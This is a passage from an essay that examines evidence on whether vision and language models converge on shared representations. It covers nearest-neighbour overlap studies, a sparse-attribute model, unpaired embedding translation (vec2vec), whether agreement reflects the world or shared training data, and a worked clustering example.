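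You et al. used the same 204 pairs of models and the same correction. Without weights, every pair scored above chance on both measures, and both scores tended to rise with model size. With weights, the two scores fell by similar proportions. The neighbour measure kept 86% of its unweighted value at a t of 1 and 39% at 0.1, while the tree measure kept 83% and 35%. At 0.01, each kept only about 6%. You et al. acknowledge that a stricter comparison must lower the scores, so they rely more on the trend, which is that larger models gain a smaller advantage as t shrinks, both locally and globally. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models.

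Keeping 39% at a t of 0.1 is about what we would see if every shared distance differed by 10%. In a space of many dimensions most distances are similar anyway, so it is not clear how much agreement a difference of only 10% indicates.

The tree is also less global than it seems, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total. This may partly explain why the two unweighted scores are so closely correlated across the 204 pairs (rank correlation 0.97). The experiment shows that agreement on relations is more robust than agreement on distances, but it is weaker evidence that the agreement extends far beyond neighbourhoods.

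### How fine the agreement is

Ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024 pictures, so some of them may not be very similar to the query. The nearest picture to a photograph of a red sports car may be a lorry if the collection has no other sports car. Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the 1,024 pictures as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. When the collection grew to 15 million, the overlap among ten neighbours between the vision model DINOv2 and a language model with about three billion parameters fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

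Two vision models or two language models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same large collections, so collection size alone cannot explain why the overlap between vision and language models fell. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, always taking the nearest 1%, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse categories but order the members of a category differently. In their example, the vision model matches a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the car's caption with one that names the same make.

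This difference comes at least partly from the two models having observed different variables, not from the choice of basis. A short caption leaves out the pose, and a photograph may not reveal the make. If these missing details were the whole explanation, longer captions should remove the gap. Koepke and colleagues tested this with generated captions for ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Agreement rose as the captions grew to between 100 and 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models.

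Their other ImageNet results fit less easily into a pattern of coarse agreement and fine disagreement. They ranked all pairs of pictures by distance in each model and correlated the rankings between models. Over the whole collection, the correlation between vision and language models was 51–58% of that among vision models. Within single classes, it was 77–85% of the corresponding level. Vision and language models therefore share much of the ordering within a class, and much of their disagreement seems to concern the arrangement of the whole collection.

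Koepke and colleagues also checked whether language models' agreement with vision models keeps growing as the language models improve. They tested 55 language models, including some stronger than any in the 2024 study. When they measured improvement by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the newer models no longer followed the earlier trend, and their agreement with DINOv2 levelled out. The trend partly continued when they used tests closer to plain text prediction. They used only one family of vision models, so agreement might still grow if language and vision models improved together.

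### Shared attributes

Bangachev and colleagues try to explain why neighbours should agree when distances do not. They propose that a model's representation of an input X has the form

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + noise.

Z is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes the input has, such as "dog", "beach" and "running". M is a list of weights for the attributes, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the columns of A are the directions in which the model stores the attributes. Z depends only on the input, but M and A can differ from model to model. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, two inputs have similar representations when they share many attributes, whatever A is. The exact distances depend on the weights, so they can differ between models.

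The argument requires the weights to stay within fixed limits, and it loses force when they vary a lot.

To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 30 representations from text, image and combined models, and compared how much the representations' neighbours overlapped before and after. The overlap usually increased, especially between images and text, and the exceptions were mostly pairs of representations of the same kind. This fits the proposal, but autoencoders also discard detail, which should make models that share only coarse categories look more alike. The partly random autoencoders described in the last section would be a useful control. If they raised the overlap just as much, the gain would not depend on having found the right directions.

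Subtracting each model's average representation also raised the overlap for every pair. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures angles from the origin, and subtracting the average moves the origin. The neighbours two models appear to share therefore depend partly on the choice of origin, which carries no information about the inputs.

The last part of the proposal, on noise, is that a model should represent common things more accurately than rare ones. The error should be proportional to 1/√f for a word of frequency f, so a word 100 times as common has a tenth of the error. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models on English words, in groups of 500 ordered by frequency. Overlap fell roughly linearly as 1/√f rose. The pattern held when they used only words that every model reads as one token, and when they tested nouns, verbs and adjectives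 separately.

### Translation without a dictionary

All these measures require paired data, such as pictures matched with their captions. A more demanding test is to translate one model's representations into another's without pairs. The vec2vec method (Jha et al., 2025) does this for text embeddings, the vectors that represent passages of text in search engines and similar tools.

The method trains a translator F from model A's space to model B's and a translator G in the other direction, and requires that G(F(a)) be close to a for every vector a. This condition, called cycle consistency, is not enough, because any reversible map satisfies it. F could turn every vector for "cat" into one for "dog" as long as G turned it back. The translated vectors must therefore also have the same overall distribution as B's own. Only the right translation meets this condition if the two clouds of vectors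 have similar, irregular shapes, whereas any rotation would meet it if the clouds were perfectly round, like the round colour space.

Successful translation is therefore evidence that much of what the parts of the cloud stand for can be inferred from its shape. It is weaker evidence about distances when the translator is a flexible network, which can stretch and bend one space to fit another, than when it is a rotation, which succeeds only if the distances already match. Later work uses simpler maps. Dar's mini-vec2vec, also from 2025, uses linear transformations. According to Koepke and colleagues, Gupta and co-workers reported in 2026 that a single orthogonal map can connect two independently trained models that place pictures and captions in a common space. That is a stronger result than agreement on neighbours, but it concerns models with the same kind of data and the same type of objective.

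Koepke and colleagues warn against extending such results to pictures and text in general. One method that matches pictures with words without paired examples was tested on collections with 100 classes, where the task takes little more than getting the coarse categories right. Translating between two text models is also easier, since models of the same kind agree on a third or more of each item's closest neighbours even in very large collections.

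### The world or the training data

If two models agree, they may have found the same structure in the world, or they may have learned from the same data. Shuffling the captions cannot distinguish these explanations, because it tests only whether a relationship exists, not what causes it.

Some of the agreement comes from training on human descriptions of images. CLIP, one of the vision models in these studies, learned from pictures with captions, and others learned from labels that people wrote. DINOv2 used neither, so it is a better test, but people still chose what to photograph. The statistical evidence is also ambiguous. Across 435 pairs of representations, Bangachev and colleagues found that agreement was higher when the smaller of the two models' training sets was larger. They point out that more data means less noise, but it probably also means more overlap, since very large collections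 of text and pictures tend to come from the same websites. The same words also tend to be common in both models' data.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes comparing models with brains as a further test. If models approach an ideal representation that brains share, larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models trained on both pictures and text should resemble brain activity more closely. But the people scanned also learned from human language, so a positive result would also fail to show whether the similarity comes from the world itself or from how humans describe it.

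*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the philosophical version of this objection, which is that similar internal structure does not determine what that structure represents. Suppose the same region in two models responds to dogs and also to foxes at dusk. Both models could represent "dog" and sometimes make mistakes, or both could correctly represent "dog or fox at dusk". Their similarity gives no reason to prefer either description. The essay suggests looking at how models use their representations in tasks, where mistaking a fox for a dog would have consequences.

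Experiments could separate the two explanations by changing one factor and holding the other fixed. In one design, pairs of models would learn about the same subjects from sources with a known overlap, ranging from full to none. If agreement reflects the world, it should persist even with no overlap. In another, a researcher would build a simulated world and edit the record of it, for instance by writing captions that mention cats with cars far more often than the simulated pictures show them together. If the language model's neighbours followed the captions and moved away from the vision model's, that would indicate that the record determines them.

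A third test is to compare models whose data come from different instruments, and there is a little evidence of this kind. According to Koepke and colleagues, Hadgi and co-workers found that models trained only on three-dimensional shapes agree less with text models, unless one carefully selects part of each representation. Tjandrasuwita and co-workers found that agreement depends on how much information two kinds of data share and how much is unique to each. We would expect both results if models learn from what their data contain. The results count against the idea that any rich source of data leads to the same representation, but they are compatible with Wentworth's weaker claim that observers draw on a common list of abstractions.

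### What shared neighbours imply for clusters

Two models can have the same categories even when their nearest neighbours overlap little. Suppose both sort 1,024 pictures into the same groups of 75, and a picture's ten nearest neighbours in each model are an independent random draw from its group. The expected overlap is 10/74, or 0.135, which is the figure that Koepke and colleagues measured. A clustering algorithm could still find identical groups in both models.

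The same model predicts an overlap of 0.014 for the single nearest neighbour, but the measured value was 0.058, so the real models also share something finer than these groups. Two models would show an overlap of 0.008 in a collection of 15 million pictures if they agreed on groups of about 1,250 pictures, which would be 12,000 fairly fine categories. But Koepke and colleagues found that most of the remaining matches at this scale were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, so the true agreement is probably coarser.

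Nor does a high overlap ensure that clusters will agree. Suppose two models place two huskies, two wolves and two foxes along a line.

| | Huskies | Wolves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0, 1 | 4, 5 | 10, 11 |
| Model B | 0, 1 | 6, 7 | 10, 11 |

Every animal has the same nearest neighbour in both models, and the two minimum spanning trees have the same links. K-means with three clusters separates huskies, wolves and foxes in both models. With two clusters, it groups the wolves with the huskies in model A and with the foxes in model B. Single-linkage clustering, which cuts the longest links of the spanning tree, gives the same results. The shared relations determine the three tight groups, but which groups join first depends on the distances between groups, and the evidence for convergence is weakest for those distances.

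As with the apple, the disagreement about the wolves comes from how much weight each property gets, not from the choice of axes. We should therefore expect different models to share categories separated by wide gaps, and to share them more reliably than the broader categories formed by merging them. Where there are no gaps, as among the colours in a photograph, two models that agree on most neighbours may still draw a boundary in different places.
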